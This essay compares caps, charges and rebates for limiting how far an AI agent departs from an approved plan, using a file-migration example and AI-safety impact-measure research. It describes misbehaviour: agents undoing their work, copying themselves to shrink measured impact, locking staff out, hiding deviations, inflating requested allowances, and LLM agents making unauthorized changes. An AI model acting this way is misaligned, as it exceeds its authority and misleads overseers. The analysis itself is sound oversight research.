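In 1955, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson wrote that work expands to fill the time available for it. He meant this as satire, but psychologists later tested it. According to a contemporary report in Time, Elliot Aronson of the University of Texas gave one group of student volunteers five minutes to prepare a talk on smoking and another group fifteen. Both groups then prepared a similar talk with no time limit. The first group again finished within five minutes, while the second took eight on average. The longer limit had apparently changed how much work the students thought a talk required, even after it was removed.

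Brannon, Hershberger and Brock (1999), in *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law*, created spare time without setting a deadline. Students expected to judge four sets of photographs of faces. Before the third set, the researchers told some of them that they would not have to do the fourth. Those students spent longer on the third set than the others. The researchers got the same result in two exact repetitions and in another experiment with a different task.

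More recent work found a much weaker effect. Goswami and Urminsky (2020), in *More time, more work*, paid 116 people $3 each to solve an online jigsaw puzzle, however long they took, and let them leave as soon as they finished. A separate group guessed how long the first group had taken, with a bonus for accuracy.

| Time limit | Actual average (minutes) | Average guess (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.24 | 3.49 |
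| 15 minutes | 2.75 | 6.89 |

People with no time limit took 2.23 minutes on average. The differences between the three actual times could be due to chance. In a second puzzle experiment by Goswami and Urminsky, people averaged 2.87 minutes under the shorter limit and 3.59 under the longer one, which was also not a significant difference. In both experiments, people with the longer limit took about a quarter longer, so there may be a modest effect that the samples were too small to confirm. But the work did not expand to fill the time, since people with fifteen minutes used less than a fifth of it. The guesses suggest why managers may find Parkinson's law more convincing than they should. People took a generous limit as a sign that the task was large, even though the researchers had told them the limits were random.

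The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. A jigsaw puzzle is finished when the last piece is in place, but a student can always improve a talk. Similarly, the language-model agents in Lamb and colleagues' experiments used more of a larger budget mainly on hard tasks they had not yet solved. Aronson's students may have used the additional time to prepare better talks. The students with the photographs are a clearer case of delay, since they had the same set to judge as everyone else, though they may have judged it more carefully.

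### Paper mills that stay below their permits

Some organizations leave most of an allowance unused. US paper mills, for example, have permits that limit how much pollution they may discharge into rivers. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, studied monthly records from 251 large mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004. On average, the mills discharged less than 40% of the oxygen-depleting waste and about 30% of the suspended solids that their permits allowed. About 1% of the mills broke a limit in an average month.

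The mills stay below their strict limits partly to leave a margin for discharges they can't predict. They treat their waste with microorganisms, whose performance depends on temperature, acidity, and other conditions that the operators can't fully control. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006) tested this explanation in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, using records from 1991 to 1999. They found that plants with more variable discharges had lower typical discharges, as expected if they leave room for bad months. The margin isn't excessive, since about half of the violations for oxygen-consuming waste in Shimshack and Ward's data came from mills that normally discharged less than half their limit.

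The size of the margin also depends on the penalty. When a state fined one mill, other mills there reduced their discharges over the following year, and most of the reduction came from mills that were already well within their permits. The fines averaged only about $32,700, but the mills probably took them as a sign that the regulator had become stricter.

A mill with limits on two pollutants will often end up far below one limit when it needs to reduce the other pollutant, because the same treatment removes both. The migration agent could behave similarly if it had separate allowances for renaming files and for changing access rights. If it was short of points for access rights, and careful checking reduced both kinds of change, it would have renaming points left over.

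Shimshack and Ward tried to explain why discharges rose and fell, but not why they stayed so low on average. Other researchers have pointed to pressure from customers and neighbours, and to treatment equipment that mills can buy only in large units. The restraint weakens when regulators monitor less. Chakraborti, in *Effects of Water Quality Monitoring on Plant-Level Pollution*, examined 264 municipal plants in three states. Plants in places where regulators had cut their monitoring of river water by 70% increased their discharges of oxygen-consuming waste by 18% to 39% relative to the rest. An unused allowance may therefore reflect good monitoring as much as a cautious executor.

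### Google's budget for failures

Organizations sometimes intend an allowance to be used up. Google's engineers set a reliability target for each service and treat the failures it permits as an "error budget" for the quarter. A service that has to answer 99.999% of requests may fail on 0.001% of them, so a fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests fail uses 20% of the budget. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, advises teams to beat the target, "but not by much". A team that hardly ever fails is probably releasing new features too slowly, and users on an unreliable phone network won't notice the extra reliability.

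The budget settles a dispute between developers, who want to release software quickly, and the engineers who keep it running. Developers can keep releasing until the budget runs out, and then releases stop while the team works on reliability. When the budget runs low, developers have a reason to test more or slow down, because they don't want to delay their next launch. An automatic monitoring system counts failures, so the developers can't understate them. Network outages also count against the budget, even if no developer caused them.

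Google can tolerate a service using its whole budget for two reasons. It sets the target by asking how much failure the service's users and owners will accept, so the budget contains no hidden reserve. The measure also treats every failed request alike, which is often reasonable for a website, though Google recognizes that it isn't always. A contacts program that fails to load profile pictures could record as many errors as one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, but Google would shut down the second one while it fixed the problem. The migration agent's points have the same weakness, so a manager could accept full use of the budget, as Google does, only if a total of 100 points was acceptable however the agent used them.

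### How far the comparison holds for an AI agent

An agent that runs once has no future budget to protect, but its allowance still expires when the task ends, so it can behave like the agency that held money back and then rushed to spend it. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) analyse a decision-maker who normally follows a standard rule but may override it a fixed number of times. The best policy is to override whenever the gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving that override for later. That value falls as the end approaches because there is less time left to use the override.

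Suppose the migration agent has one permitted departure from its plan and four folders left. Half of all folders offer no useful shortcut. The others offer one that settles up to 20 more files, with every amount equally likely. At the first folder, the agent should use its departure only for a gain of at least 9.7 files. The threshold falls to 7.8 at the second folder and 5 at the third, and at the last folder any gain is enough.

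Many low-value deviations on Sunday night don't prove that the agent was protecting next month's allowance, because an agent with no future allowance would show a similar pattern. The better test is whether the late deviations raised the score at all, since an agent with nothing to protect has no reason to seek out useless ones.

Whether the rush happens depends on how much the gains from overriding vary. Pokharel and colleagues show that a decision-maker should wait if a few overrides would bring very large gains, and should override early and routinely if the gains are all similar. The overall size of the gains doesn't change how often the decision-maker overrides, because multiplying every gain by ten also multiplies the value of waiting by ten.

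Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers choose between emergency shelter and a scarcer form of longer-term housing. The caseworkers overrode the usual rule most often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, the opposite of the federal agencies' pattern. They also overrode it more often to place people in a type of housing that had recent openings. Staffing and the timing of new cases could explain the early peak, and the caseworkers had no explicit quota of overrides, so the records don't confirm the model. They do show that people with limited discretion don't always rush to use it at the end.

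The ratchet effect requires more of an AI agent, which has to care about its results over several jobs and know, or have learned, that the points it uses now will affect the points it gets later. A developer could create this incentive by training an agent on its combined score over a series of linked jobs.

The same behaviour could also arise without planning. Suppose a company tries several versions of an agent for a year and keeps the one that settles the most files. If each version's allowance depends on its own past use, versions that waste points will keep large allowances and may settle more files in the difficult months. The company would then select a wasteful version even though no version had tried to protect its allowance.

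People can also pass their own incentives on to the agents they manage. If next year's limit on unplanned changes for the whole IT department depends on how many its agents make this year, the manager has a reason to tell them to use their full allowance. Each agent would then use up its allowance because it was told to, and changing how the agent is scored would not address the cause.

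## Charging for deviation from the first unit

Instead of fixing a limit, a manager can charge for deviation from the first unit on. In the worked example, where x units of deviation give a score of V(x) = 100 + 12x − x², an executor that pays p per unit maximizes

100 + 12x − x² − px.

Its best choice is x = 6 − p/2, for any charge up to 12.

| Charge per unit | Deviation | Score before the charge |
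|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 136 |
| 4 | 4 | 132 |
| 8 | 2 | 120 |
| 12 | 0 | 100 |

A charge of 4 has the same result as a cap of 4 because that cap's shadow price is also 4. At a charge of 12, even the first shortcut is not worth taking. A cap of 9 has no effect here, but even a small charge removes the shortcuts that add almost nothing to the score.

### Exact penalties

Control engineers use penalties to keep a machine running when it can't stay within all its limits. Many industrial controllers repeatedly plan a short way ahead and carry out the first step of each plan. If a disturbance pushes a tank past its temperature limit, there may be no plan that satisfies every limit, which leaves the controller with no action to take. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) replaces limits with penalties for exceeding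 them, so that the controller can always compute an action.

Engineers call such a penalty exact if the controller still respects the limits whenever it can. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) achieves this by making the penalty large enough. Suppose the executor in the worked example is charged only for deviation beyond 4. At 4, further deviation is worth 4 per unit to the executor, so any charge above 4 per unit keeps it at the limit, while with a charge of 3 it deviates by 4.5. If the limit is zero, the charge applies from the first unit and has to be at least 12 to prevent any deviation.

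The penalty therefore has to exceed the limit's shadow price in every situation the controller might meet. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) notes that this figure is hard to calculate. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning language models, proves that when there are several limits, each needs a large enough penalty of its own. For example, a high penalty for changing access rights would not make up for a low one for renaming files.

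The form of the penalty also matters. If the penalty for x units of deviation is kx², the first small deviation adds almost nothing to it. The executor chooses x = 6/(1 + k), which shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* explains that engineers usually add a term proportional to the violation, and warns that making this term very large can have drawbacks.

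For an executor, an exact penalty should prevent all deviation except what the task needs, but this works only if finishing the task is a fixed requirement. Suppose the manager of the file migration sets a penalty of 1.5 files per point of deviation. Renaming a file whose name contains a colon settles one more file but uses one point, so the agent leaves all thirty such files behind. If the manager also requires the agent to settle every file, the agent renames the thirty, uses 30 points, and takes no optional shortcuts.

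### When deviation becomes more valuable

How well a fixed charge limits deviation depends on the manager's estimate of what deviation is worth. Suppose an unexpected problem makes shortcuts more useful, and the score becomes 100 + 24x − x². Deviation rises from 4 to 10 under a charge of 4, but stays at 4 under a cap of 4, where the shadow price rises from 4 to 16. A charge of 12, which had prevented all deviation, now allows 6 units.

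The same thing can happen when the agent discovers a better shortcut. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per token on the silent teacher, but once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was "swamped and ignored". They found that with a penalty large enough to prevent this, the agent "never gets off the ground".

The worked example suggests why no single charge would work. Suppose a beginner's improvements are worth at most 3 per unit of deviation, while a strategy it could discover later is worth 24 for the first unit. A charge of 4 would block the improvements but still allow 10 units of the later strategy.

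### Prices and quantities

A charge can still be the better rule when a manager is unsure what deviation is worth. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares a planner who sets a price and lets the producer choose how much to make with one who orders a set amount. Both methods can give the same result if the planner knows all the costs and benefits. When the planner is unsure of the costs, only a price lets the amount vary with them.

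Suppose the first unit of deviation on any weekend is equally likely to be worth 16 or 8 to the executor, and each further unit is worth 2 less than the one before. The manager can't tell in advance which it will be. The table shows the best charge and the best cap for two patterns of harm. Value is the executor's gain minus the harm.

| Harm from deviation | Best charge | Average value | Best cap | Average value |
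|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for every unit | 4 | 20 | 6 | 18 |
| None up to 4 units, then 20 for each | 8 | 24 | 4 | 32 |

When every unit of deviation does the same harm, a charge of 4 makes the executor deviate by 6 on high-value weekends and 2 on the others, both of which are ideal. When harm begins suddenly after 4 units, the charge has to be 8 to keep the executor from passing that point on a high-value weekend. On a low-value weekend, the same charge stops it from taking even harmless shortcuts.

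Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over an ordered quantity is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

Applying it to deviation means treating restraint as the product. C″ is how quickly the executor's gain per unit falls as it deviates more, −B″ is how quickly the harm per unit rises, and σ² is the variance of the gain per unit. A charge is better than an order if the gain falls faster than the harm rises. In the first row of the table, σ² is 16, C″ is 2 and B″ is 0, so Δ, the charge's advantage over an order to deviate by exactly 4, is 4. The order would average 16. A cap does a little better than the order because it can be set higher and the executor can stay below it.

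Charges work badly when the gain per unit hardly falls as the agent deviates more. If the migration agent finds 5,000 apparent duplicates and saves the same amount of time by setting each one aside, a charge slightly above that saving stops it from setting any aside, while one slightly below lets it set aside all 5,000.

Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the comparison between a charge and a cap unless it is linked to uncertainty about the gain. If shortcuts are most valuable when they are also most harmful, the link favors a cap, because a charge would let the executor deviate most when deviation is most harmful. A proxy objective could easily create this link, since an unusually large gain in score may come from an error in the score.

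Weitzman thought that prices could be disastrous far more often than quantities, and that planners would often prefer quantities to protect against very bad mistakes. One example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes may be inefficient, but offering a price for them risks getting too few. The case for prices is stronger when many independent producers make the same thing, because those with low costs then produce more. A company with twenty migration agents could similarly use one charge to direct deviation to the offices where it helps most, if it could tolerate some uncertainty about the total.

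### Three measures of impact

Penalizing deviation requires a way to measure it. AI safety researchers have proposed several impact measures that would remove the need for a list of penalties. They share the general form set out earlier, in which the agent's score falls by λ times its distance from some baseline.

Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the world with how it would have been if nobody had switched the agent on. According to Lindner and colleagues, the two stressed that the comparison should use meaningful, fairly coarse features, because almost any action changes countless small details. They also preferred to compare the probabilities of outcomes rather than two predicted histories, which can diverge for reasons unrelated to the agent.

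Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability measure instead penalizes the average reduction in reachable states of the world compared with the baseline. If eight arrangements of the company's files were possible before the agent deleted a folder and only four are possible afterwards, the deletion has made half of them unreachable. Renaming a file incurs almost no penalty, because anyone can change the name back.

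Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alex Turner and others, replaces the count of states with a set of auxiliary goals. It asks how well the agent could achieve each goal after an action, compared with after doing nothing. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), write the agent's reward as

R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, ∅ is doing nothing, N is the number of auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ is how well the agent could do on goal i from then on. Suppose an action lowers the agent's ability to restore the old folders from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises its ability to free disk space from 0.6 to 0.8. The changes average 0.3 in size, so the charge is 0.3λ. Increases count because an agent that gains the power to do many things, for example by giving itself administrator rights,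 has also had a large impact.

### Choosing the strength of the charge

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested their penalty in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells move and grow. The agent earned reward for building grey cells in marked places. The side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward. The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which software generated from random exploration.

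| λ | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No charge | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

A weak penalty halved the agent's side effects while barely reducing its reward. With a stronger penalty (λ = 5), the agent stopped moving. These were small agents in a game, but the results show that the range of useful penalties can be narrow.

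Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, had earlier worked out how to search for that range safely. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, values a plan with score u and impact I at

u − I/R,

where u lies between 0 and 1 and R equals 1/λ. A small R makes the charge heavy. The designer starts with an R so small that the agent does nothing, then raises it slowly until the agent chooses a satisfactory plan.

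The danger is that a catastrophic plan might become the best one before a reasonable plan does. Suppose that reasonable plans score from 0.4 to 0.7 and have an impact of at most 3, while every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 30. When R reaches 10, the best reasonable plan loses at most 3/10 = 0.3 to the charge. It is still worth at least 0.4, so it beats any plan that scores below 0.4. A catastrophic plan scores at most 1, so it can't beat doing nothing until R passes 30. It can't beat even the worst reasonable plan until R passes 45, because it scores at most 0.6 more and has at least 27 more impact.

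The designer therefore has a wide margin, and finding it takes only a rough idea of how reasonable plans score and how much more impact catastrophes have. But the margin is relative, so it doesn't show that any particular starting value is safe. TurnTrout suggests starting with the impact of making one paperclip and raising R by that amount each time. The method also relies on the measure giving every catastrophe a high impact.

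Designers often search for a suitable λ by lowering it in fixed steps. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take an agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In the example, R = 10 corresponds to λ = 0.1 and R = 45 to about 0.022. Someone who started at λ = 1 and reduced it by 0.2 each time would skip both values, going from 0.2 to no charge.

Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, argued for capping impact instead of charging for it. If the AI found a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a charge would let the utility outweigh the impact, but Hobson would not want the plan to go ahead because it probably involves taking over the universe. TurnTrout replied that utility in the model can't exceed 1 and that the theorem covers such cases when its conditions hold. TurnTrout also said there were good theoretical reasons to avoid caps, but granted that the safety condition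 for a cap is simpler, since it requires only that the first catastrophe within reach has sufficiently more impact than the first reasonable plan.

The reply works because, when the score is limited, the charge acts as a cap. No plan can gain more than 1, so none with an impact above R is worth carrying out. But this cap may be very loose. If the migration agent can settle at most 40,000 files and each point lowers its score by one file, the charge guarantees only that it won't use more than 40,000 points. Hobson's objection therefore still applies wherever the score has no upper limit or the charge is small compared with the highest possible score.

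TurnTrout's preference for a charge makes most sense when catastrophic plans score only slightly higher than reasonable ones. Suppose a reasonable plan scores 0.70 with an impact of 3, and a catastrophic one scores 0.71 with an impact of 30. An agent with a cap of 30 takes the catastrophic plan for the extra 0.01. Under a charge, it wouldn't choose that plan until R reached 27/0.01 = 2,700. A charge is therefore safer when a catastrophe falls within the cap and adds little to the score, but a cap is safer when the catastrophe would add an enormous amount.

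### Undoing the work, or not starting it

If an agent is penalized for the difference between the final state of the world and what would have happened without it, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. Lindner and colleagues describe a case from Krakovna's research in which an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have fallen if the agent had done nothing. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate unchanged.

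*Towards a New Impact Measure* prevents this by charging for each action separately, so that a later reversal can't cancel an earlier charge. But some reversals are useful. In another of Krakovna's examples, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the agent was already charged for the broken vase when it opened the door, closing the door doesn't reduce its total charge. The migration agent would have the same problem after using 5 points to open a folder temporarily, since it would get no points back for closing the folder.

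Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved, because software would have to distinguish a task's intended consequences from its other effects. An approved plan makes this easier. The copied files are part of the plan, so the agent has no reason to delete them. The manager could return most of the 5 points once the folder is closed, but not all of them, because people may have read its contents by then.

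A heavy penalty can also make doing nothing the best choice, as in SafeLife. Lindner and colleagues expect this problem to be worse where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, since every action would then be heavily penalized. It may also be worse for more capable agents, which can foresee more of the consequences they would be penalized for. Reducing the penalty allows ordinary actions again, but may also allow harmful ones if the measure of deviation doesn't distinguish between the two.

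Depending on the baseline, a large impact can go unpenalized. Arbital credits Armstrong with an example in which two AIs share a task and either would finish it alone if the other stopped. Each compares its actions with doing nothing, finds that the outcome would be almost the same, and concludes that it has almost no impact. An agent could even build a backup of itself to make its own measured impact small. An agent can also lower its measured impact by preventing other people from changing things. A migration agent penalized for every difference from the planned folders might lock the staff out of the new server.

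Like a cap, a charge has no effect on harm that the measure leaves out. It also gives the executor more reason than a cap does to hide deviations. The executor in the worked example doesn't use all of its allowance under a cap of 9, so it gains nothing by hiding a unit, but a charge of 4 per unit would let it gain 4 for each unit it hides, however small its total. A manager who charges from the first unit therefore needs a reliable count even for small jobs.

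### Charges on language-model agents

Agents with no penalty for deviation often make changes nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change with a list of what the user had authorized. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. On 115 of the tasks, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced the rate by 52% to 71% for three models, but also reduced the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points.

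That study's results suggest that a charge would help least when requests are ambiguous, though the study didn't test one. When a request was ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward an email that could have meant either of two, the models acted without asking 38.8% of the time. On clear requests, they made unauthorized changes in 8.4% of runs. A charge discourages only deviations that the agent recognizes, and an agent that has picked the wrong email may believe it is following instructions.

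Language models also respond poorly to penalties in some settings. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that as the penalty for wrong answers rose, the models' average results became strongly negative, although they would have done much better by acting on their own stated confidence. The formula x = 6 − p/2 assumes an executor that weighs the charge correctly, so telling an agent about a charge may not have the predicted effect.

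Training can make an agent respond more closely to a penalty, but the agent may neglect whatever the reward leaves out. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trained an agent that can start work while the user is still speaking, with penalties for needless talk and for voicing its private reasoning. The agent became more accurate but "optimized exactly what was priced". On one measure, its rate of using a tool before the user had finished speaking fell from 100% to 21%. The released version adds a reward term for acting early.

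A third option is to have separate software apply the charge when it selects the agent's next action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, in text adventure games with moral choices. Claude scored the available actions for usefulness, and five copies of a smaller model scored them on matters such as honesty and fairness. The charge for an action grew with the difference between its scores from the smaller model and those of the safest action. The software then chose the action with the highest usefulness score after the charge.

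Overman and Bayati didn't fix the strength of the charge in advance. After each step, the software changed λ by

η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the number of avoidable violations in that step, α is the target rate, and η is the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and a target of 15%, one violation raised λ by 0.085 and each clean step lowered it by 0.015. The table gives averages from ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

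| Target rate | Actual violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No charge | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, violations fell by about two fifths with no clear loss of reward, but stricter targets reduced the reward. In a separate coding test, the actual rate stayed within four percentage points of every target. The adjustment overcomes much of the weakness of a fixed charge, because the charge rises when harmful actions become more attractive. But it rises only after someone has observed the harm, and Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. In the games, another copy of Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations, so any it missed would not have raised the charge.

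They also prove that a high enough charge always makes the agent choose the safest action. The threshold is the largest gain in usefulness per unit of charge that any other action offers, which is 12 in the worked example. The proof assumes that the smaller models score every other action differently from the safest one. If they gave a harmful action the same score as the safest one, no charge could stop the agent from taking it.

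The target rate is itself an allowance, and the adjustment rule tends to bring violations up to it. Each step without a violation lowers the charge, λ, until violations become common enough to raise it again. In the coding test, Overman and Bayati kept λ from falling below zero. Their basic rule has no such floor, so after enough steps without a violation, λ would become negative and reward deviation.

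## Caps that pay nothing for what is left unspent

The simplest allowance for the migration is a cap of 100 points, with a score that ignores how many points the agent leaves unused. Its weakness is that the agent will use 60 more points to settle one extra file. But rewarding the agent for leaving points unused also has drawbacks.

### Corrections that thrift discourages

Suppose the agent finds that the payroll program still looks for its spreadsheet on the old server. Pointing it to the new server uses 20 points and settles no files. If every unspent point earns a rebate of one file, the correction lowers the agent's score by 20, so the agent leaves payroll broken. Under a cap with no rebate, the correction doesn't lower the score as long as the agent has points to spare.

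A rebate can reward an agent for doing no work. In an office with only 60 files, an agent that needs 70 of its 100 points to move them all scores 60 + 30 = 90, but it scores 100 if it does nothing and keeps the whole rebate. A rebate also rewards false records. An agent that has used 35 points under a plain cap of 100 gains nothing by logging a renamed file as part of the plan. With a rebate, each such entry raises its score as much as moving one more file.

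These advantages shrink when the agent has a use for every point under the cap. If it could settle 30 more files with its last 20 points, using them to fix payroll means giving up those files, and hiding 20 points of deviation would let it settle 30 more. The plain cap therefore protects corrections only if it is loose enough to leave the agent with unused points. A manager who expects the agent to use them all could set aside separate points for repairs, which the agent may not use for shortcuts.

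The agent has no reason to withhold a correction, but its score gives it no reason to make one either. Fixing payroll, like restyling folder names, adds nothing to the score, so whether the agent makes the fix depends on its training and instructions.

A little evidence suggests that performance doesn't suffer when agents get no reward for leaving budget unspent. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, agents trained with Gate, which ignores unspent budget, did about as well as agents trained with Linear-Cost, which penalized spending from the first step. Those budgets covered steps and tokens, though, and leaving a token unused rarely means that a repair somebody needed goes undone.

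### What a rebate changes

In the worked example with a cap of 4, a rebate of r per unused unit gives the executor

V(x) + r(4 − x) = 100 + 12x − x² + 4r − rx.

The term 4r doesn't depend on what the executor does, so the rebate affects the executor's choice exactly as a charge of r per unit of deviation would. The executor's best deviation is 6 − r/2 or 4, whichever is lower.

| Rebate per unit | Deviation | Score before the rebate | Rebate paid |
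|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 132 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 132 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 132 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 127 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 120 | 16 |
| 12 | 0 | 100 | 48 |

A rebate on unused deviation has no effect until it exceeds 4 per unit, the shadow price of the cap. If the manager offers 3, the executor still uses its full allowance, because the last unit of deviation is worth 4 to it, and the manager pays out nothing.

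Under a cap of 9, the executor stops at 6 on its own. A small rebate of 1 reduces deviation to 5.5 and lowers the score by only 0.25. Small rebates therefore remove only deviation that brings little or no gain. A maximizer under a binding cap has hardly any such deviation, since pointless changes would use up points it could put to better use.

The effect on honesty follows the same pattern, since a small rebate creates a motive to conceal only where there was none. With a cap of 4, the executor gains 3 by hiding a unit, because it can then deviate by 5 and score 135 instead of 132. A rebate of 2 doesn't change this. With a cap of 9, the executor gains nothing by hiding a unit without the rebate, but gains 2 with it.

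Unlike a charge, a rebate also gives the executor a reason to seek a larger cap, because each added unit is worth r to it whether it needs the unit or not. The migration agent drafted its own plan, so with a rebate it would gain by persuading the manager that the job needs 200 points.

### Choosing the least deviation among equals

A tie-breaking rule removes pointless deviation without rewarding the agent for unspent points. The agent picks the plan with the highest score and, if several tie, the one that uses the fewest points. It therefore won't restyle the folder names, which adds nothing to the score. But it also won't make the payroll repair, which adds nothing either, unless the manager lists such repairs as part of the job.

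Exact ties are rare for an agent that estimates its scores. If it predicts 39,900.2 files from one plan and 39,900.1 from another, the rule doesn't apply, even if the first plan uses twice as many points, so a workable rule needs some tolerance. Suppose the executor in the worked example must choose the plan with the least deviation among all those within 0.25 of the best permitted score. Under a cap of 9, its deviation falls from 6 to 5.5. Under a cap of 4, it falls only from 4 to 3.94, because the last units of deviation add more to the score there.

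### Expiry and carry-over for executors

Unused allowance can expire at the end of a job or carry over to the next. Suppose the company moves two offices on successive weekends, with a cap of 4 on deviation in each move. Deviating by x adds 4x − x² to the score in the first move, which is easy, and 16x − x² in the second, which is hard.

| Rule | Deviation, first weekend | Deviation, second weekend | Total gain |
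|---|---|---|---|
| Unused allowance expires | 2 | 4 | 52 |
| Unused allowance carries over | 1 | 7 | 66 |

If unspent units expire, the executor takes every shortcut that helps on the first weekend, lets 2 units lapse, and then reaches the cap on the second. If they carry over, it saves 3 units for the hard job, and the last unit it spends is worth 2 on both weekends. It passes up any first-weekend shortcut worth less than 2 per unit, just as it would if offered a rebate of 2 per unit. Carry-over therefore gives an executor a reason to economize without the manager paying anything.

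But the executor now deviates by 7 in a single weekend. If the manager chose 4 because harm rises steeply beyond that point, carry-over defeats the purpose of the cap. Unused points also build up over time, so an agent that gets 100 points a month and uses 40 could enter the twelfth month with 760. Limiting how much it may carry over, as Congress did for the Justice Department, would keep the total down. With a limit of 25 points, the agent could never have more than 125.

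An allowance that expires each week encourages the agent to use what is left on minor shortcuts late on Sunday night, much as federal agencies rush to spend their budgets in the last week of the fiscal year. Letting the agent carry over what it hasn't used prevents this only if its objective includes the next job. An agent that was rewarded for one job at a time in training will treat every allowance as one that expires.

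### Dividing the allowance over steps

A cap on the whole weekend would let the agent use all 100 points in the first hour. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, instead turns the allowance into a threshold for each step. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the threshold is

τ = g · R / n,

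where R is the allowance still unused and n is the number of steps left. The factor g is at most 1 and shrinks in riskier conditions, such as dense traffic around a car. If the agent proposes an action that would cost more than τ, separate software replaces it with a safer one.

The migration agent with 100 points, 50 steps and g = 1 starts with a threshold of 2 points. That is enough to rename a file or set aside a duplicate, but not to change who can open a folder, which uses 5. If the agent uses nothing for 30 steps, the threshold reaches 100/20 = 5, which allows the folder change. If it has still used nothing with five steps left, the threshold reaches 20, which allows it to reconfigure the payroll program. On the last step it could use all 100 points at once. Because the rule carries unused allowance forward within the job, large changes become possible late, whether or not the job needs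 them then.

An action that respects the threshold uses at most 1/n of the remaining budget R, so R/n, the amount left for each later step, stays the same or rises. The threshold can therefore tighten only because of g, or because even the safest action on some step exceeded it. This allows less tightening than is suggested by Tomashevskiy's statement that the threshold tightens once the agent has run up costs. The 1/n limit also means that an agent that always respects the threshold never exceeds its total budget.

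In four simulated driving tasks, Tomashevskiy ran the same trained driver with and without this protection. The protection reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The protected car usually came closer to other vehicles or road edges than the unprotected one, which Tomashevskiy takes as a sign that the software blocked dangerous moves without imposing wide margins everywhere. This comparison can't show how much a moving threshold adds to a fixed one, because the unprotected car had neither.

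A threshold on each step also gives the agent a reason to divide large changes into small ones. Opening a shared folder to all staff would exceed a threshold of 2, but moving its files one by one into a folder that is already open might not.

### Releasing more on request

The manager could give the agent 40 points to use freely and keep the other 60 until the agent asks for them and explains why. The manager can then consider the value of the payroll repair, which the score does not count. If the agent asks for the 60 points to set aside more duplicates, the manager can refuse.

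Asking usually has some drawback for the executor, if only a delay, and this discourages trivial requests. Suppose the delay from a request lowers the executor's score in the worked example by 10 units. If it could use 2 units of allowance without asking, it would still ask for 4 more, because going from 2 to 6 raises its score by 16. If it could use 4 units without asking, it would not ask for more, because going from 4 to 6 adds only 4. Under a plain cap, nothing discourages the executor from using more of the allowance for even a small gain.

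Requests also take the manager's time. *Ask Less, Ask Better* tested limits on optional questions with simulated users. In one set of tests, allowing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 two questions roughly halved the demand on users' attention without lowering the model's average reward. Allowing the newer GPT-6 Astra one question cut that demand by 39% but lowered its reward by 2.5 points. The best limit depended on how much the study valued users' attention, so a busy manager should permit fewer requests and release more points at a time.

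The reason's value depends on how well the executor understands the situation and how carefully the manager reviews the request. An executor that mistakes the live system for a duplicate will give an honest reason for deleting it, and a manager who approves nearly everything has in effect granted all 100 points at the start. The manager should also never combine requests with a rebate for unused points, because the executor would then gain by requesting points it doesn't intend to use.

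### A duty to stay below the limit

Radiation protection rules require employers to keep workers under a maximum dose and also to keep every dose as low as reasonably achievable, taking costs and benefits into account. A hospital whose staff are all under the limit can still fail the second requirement if a cheap screen would have reduced their doses further.

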